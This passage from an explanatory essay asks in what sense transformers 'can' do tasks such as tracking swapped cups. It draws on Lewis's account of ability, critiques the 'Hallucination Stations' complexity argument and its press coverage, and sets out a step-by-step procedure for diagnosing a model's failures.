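People who agree about all of this may still disagree about whether transformers "can" track the cups. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) gives a general explanation of such disagreements. According to Lewis, saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Unlike an ape, Lewis can speak Finnish, because his larynx and nervous system allow it. Yet he can't serve as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he never learned the language. Both statements are true because they take different facts into account. The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed a similar account, in which "can" means being compatible with a body of facts and "must" means following from it.

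For a transformer, the facts in question are the weights, the number of layers, the number of tokens and so on. The answer for five cups changes with them:

| Held fixed | Free to vary | Can it track five cups at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| weights of the Pythia models trained by Li and colleagues; one pass | nothing | no, accuracy drops soon after 100 moves |
| number of layers; one pass | weights | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
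| one pass | weights; layers may grow with the logarithm of the length | yes |
| number of layers | weights; about one intermediate token per move | yes |
| weights | an interpreter with enough memory | yes, if the model writes a correct program |

To say that a transformer can do a task means that at least one of the setups the speaker allows does it, and to say that it cannot means that none does. Allowing more setups can therefore turn a "cannot" into a "can" but never the reverse. Letting weights, training, tokens and tools all vary makes it easier to show that a transformer can do a task and harder to show that it can't.

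The prompt can also affect which tasks a model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that evaluates any constant-depth threshold circuit written in its prompt. One fixed set of weights can therefore do any task in TC0 if the prompt writer supplies the circuit.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to Lewis's account because speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. This matters less for a transformer, because the weights, the prompt and the rule for choosing tokens together determine the output. Garrett also objects that speaking Finnish is compatible with irrelevant facts, such as who is president, but that gives nobody the ability to speak it. This objection does apply to transformers. It is true that an untrained network can compute parity if we hold only its design fixed, but that is no use to anyone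 who wants an answer from it.

Garrett also cites James Van Cleve's complaint that, on Lewis's account, whether a man facing a crocodile can escape has no answer until we choose which facts to hold fixed. When we ask what a language model can do, our purpose usually settles that choice. A customer can change the prompt, the token budget and the tools, but not the weights. A developer can retrain the model, and a theorist can consider every possible setting of the weights.

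### The argument of *Hallucination Stations*

A public dispute in January 2026 turned on what to hold fixed. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin had posted a short paper the previous July. Few people noticed it until the magazine Wired covered it. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that language models, and agents built on them, can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check whether others have done so correctly. Their argument has four steps:

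1. Self-attention on $N$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers, takes about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, whatever the tokens mean.
2. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
3. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, some problems need more steps than this.
4. So if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, with $n < N$, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate".

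The argument works on long enough inputs when the model must answer a yes-or-no question in one forward pass. The TC0 bound is stronger here because it also applies to some tasks that need far fewer than $N^2$ steps. Tracking the cups takes only about $n$ steps, but one pass can't do it at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Even for one pass, a prompt may have to be very long before a task needs more operations than the model performs. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct processed any 17-token prompt, which is about 6.4 billion per token, or roughly two for each of the model's weights. A task with $n^3$ steps exceeds $6.4 \times 10^9 \times n$ only when $n$ is above 80,000. Attention raises that threshold further because it uses more operations per token as the prompt grows, so counting operations cannot rule out such a task for shorter prompts.

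The argument fails when it moves from one token to a whole response. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that each output token requires its own calculation, but their theorem accounts for only one of these calculations. hwayne, a user of the programming forum Lobsters, compared this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. An agent makes many passes through the model, so a limit on each pass doesn't limit the agent in the same way.

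The theorems about chains of thought allow a corrected version, in which a limit remains but rises with the number of intermediate tokens.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra tokens in reasoning models help, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. One of their reasons is that a single reasoning step may itself be too complex for a forward pass, but the constructions for chains of thought divide the work into steps that are small enough. Their stronger reason is that models have far too few tokens for many tasks. At one token per step, 64,000 tokens cover $n^3$ steps only up to $n = 40$, and $n = 1{,}000$ would take a billion tokens. Developers set token budgets, however, so this limit doesn't come from the architecture.

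### Examples that do not reach the limit

Sikka and Sikka's examples support their theorem less well than they appear to. Listing every string of $k$ tokens takes exponentially many steps, but it also produces exponentially many tokens, and the model makes a new pass for each one. The list of ten-bit strings has 1,024 entries, and each entry after the first is just the previous one plus 1. Sikka and Sikka say that finding the number of strings is just as hard as listing them, but that number is $2^{10}$, which takes nine multiplications to compute.

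The paper's second example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the school method, which takes about $n^3$ steps. At one token per number, the matrices alone fill $2n^2$ tokens. For $n = 100$, the prompt length $N$ is at least 20,000 tokens, so $N^2$ is at least 400 million. The multiplication takes only about one million steps, which is well below the paper's threshold.

In the third example, one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities, and another must verify the claim. Sikka and Sikka calculate that this means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes. But an exact method that builds the best long routes from the best short ones takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, or 420 million for 20. Nobody knows a fast way to verify such a claim for large numbers of cities.

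From this example they conclude that agents generally can't check one another's work. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, notes that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it. To check whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, for example, one can choose a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. For $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrices, this takes three million multiplications instead of a billion. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million.

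The paper also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, without carrying out the task, so a high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean a high error rate.

### How the press reported it

Futurism reported that the study claimed to prove mathematically that models fail beyond a certain complexity. It described that level as "pretty low" and noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. The Romanian outlet HotNews.ro, summarising Gizmodo's coverage, said in its headline that today's AI would hit a mathematical wall. An opinion piece in Financial Express said that a transformer performs a finite amount of computation "for each response". That wording omits the distinction between computation for one token and for many, on which the dispute depends.

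Vishal Sikka's position is more moderate than the headlines. He told Wired that there is "no way" language models can be reliable, but he also said that components built around a "pure" language model can overcome its inherent limitation. The paper likewise limits its claims to individual models. It says that several models working together can achieve more, and it mentions systems that combine a language model with more rigorous methods. Its advice to take extreme care where accuracy matters doesn't depend on the theorem.

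Financial Express raises the serious objection that a model relying on tools can make a mistake before the tool runs, because it has to call the tool at the right time and describe the problem correctly. But recognising a matrix multiplication is much easier than carrying one out, and a developer can require the model to use a calculator every time. Tests can show whether a given checkpoint calls its tools when it should.

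### From Turing completeness to "no limits"

A transformer with suitable weights and unlimited tokens and memory can eventually solve any decidable problem, but not every checkpoint can. It would be the opposite mistake to conclude that transformers have no important limits because they are Turing complete. hwayne comes close to this in a comment, adding that enough predictions can eventually solve any decidable problem.

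Boman describes a proof of Turing completeness by Schuurmans and colleagues, in which a model with a fixed context window moves along a generated text of unlimited length, and the text outside the window serves as memory. Boman concludes that general statements about what transformers can compute are unhelpful unless they specify the resources.

Ordinary generation with a fixed window has no such memory. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the contents of the window determine everything it writes next. With two possible tokens and a window of three, only eight different windows exist, so the text must start repeating within eight steps. Real windows are large enough that this repetition isn't the practical problem, but they still hold little data. A window of 100,000 tokens, at 16 bits each, holds about 200 kilobytes, which is too small for the roughly 21 million intermediate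 results that the exact method stores for 20 cities.

Even a Turing-complete transformer cannot solve undecidable problems. No computer can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, so no transformer can either, however many tokens it uses.

### Working through one failure

Suppose a language model reads a list of 200 swaps of five cups, has to answer immediately, and gets the final order wrong. To find out what the failure shows, a tester should first repeat the test with many new lists. Guessing among all 120 possible orders would be right 0.8% of the time. But an even number of swaps can produce only 60 of those orders, so a model that had learned only this rule would be right 1.7% of the time.

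The next step is to check the task's complexity class. The TC0 bound doesn't give a length at which a network must fail, but Merrill and Sabharwal's fit to trained networks suggests that about 21 layers are enough for 200 moves. The same test with three cups is a useful comparison because it is within TC0. If the model fails that test too, the bound can't be the whole explanation.

The tester can then change one thing at a time:

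| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| shorter lists | errors even after two or three swaps | the model misreads the task or hasn't learned a single update |
| shorter lists | accuracy falls as lists get longer | errors build up, or the model's method covers only a limited length |
| more layers, same training | the longest solvable list doubles with every few layers | depth limits the method that training finds |
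| more layers, same training | no improvement | the obstacle is probably something other than depth |
| room to write every row | success | the model can do the updates but not combine them in one pass |
| room to write every row | failure | the first wrong row shows where the chain broke |
| different wording | success | the original failure depended on the wording |
| different wording | failure in every format | stronger evidence about this checkpoint, but none about the architecture |
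| training on intermediate rows | success on new lists of 200 | this design can do the task at this length, and the original training had not found a solution |
| training on intermediate rows | failure | this recipe did not find a solution |

The token budget has to be large enough for the model to write out every step. Writing five letters after each of 200 swaps takes 1,000 tokens, so a failure with a limit of 500 would show only that the model ran out of tokens. The layer test is practical only for someone who can train models, because released models with different depths also differ in width and training data.

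Even if writing the rows helps, the model may not be using what it wrote. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after four kinds of intermediate text: the model's own, a correct one, one with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. In the cups task, a tester could exchange two letters in the row after swap 120. If the model uses the rows it wrote, the same two letters should be exchanged in the final row. If irrelevant text helps as much as the correct rows, the extra positions matter more than their content.

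Boman measures the effect of a change as the error rate before it minus the error rate after it. If the model is wrong on 60% of lists when it answers at once and on 15% when it writes every row, the effect is 45 percentage points. He warns that a lower error rate doesn't identify a single cause, since several parts of the system may interact. He reports no experiments, so we don't yet know how useful the procedure is.

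The comparison of formats fits a later view of Lewis's that Garrett describes. On that view, someone is able to do something if no obstacle prevents it, and an obstacle must remain when circumstances change slightly. A failure that disappears when the cups become variables in a program doesn't meet this condition.

Tools should come last, because an interpreter can hide every failure in the table. If the model then gets the right row, it can turn the list into a program. If it still fails, the tester can read what it wrote. If the program swaps the wrong cups, the model probably made a mistake in translation. If there is no program, the model didn't use the tool, and the tester can check whether explicitly telling it to is enough.
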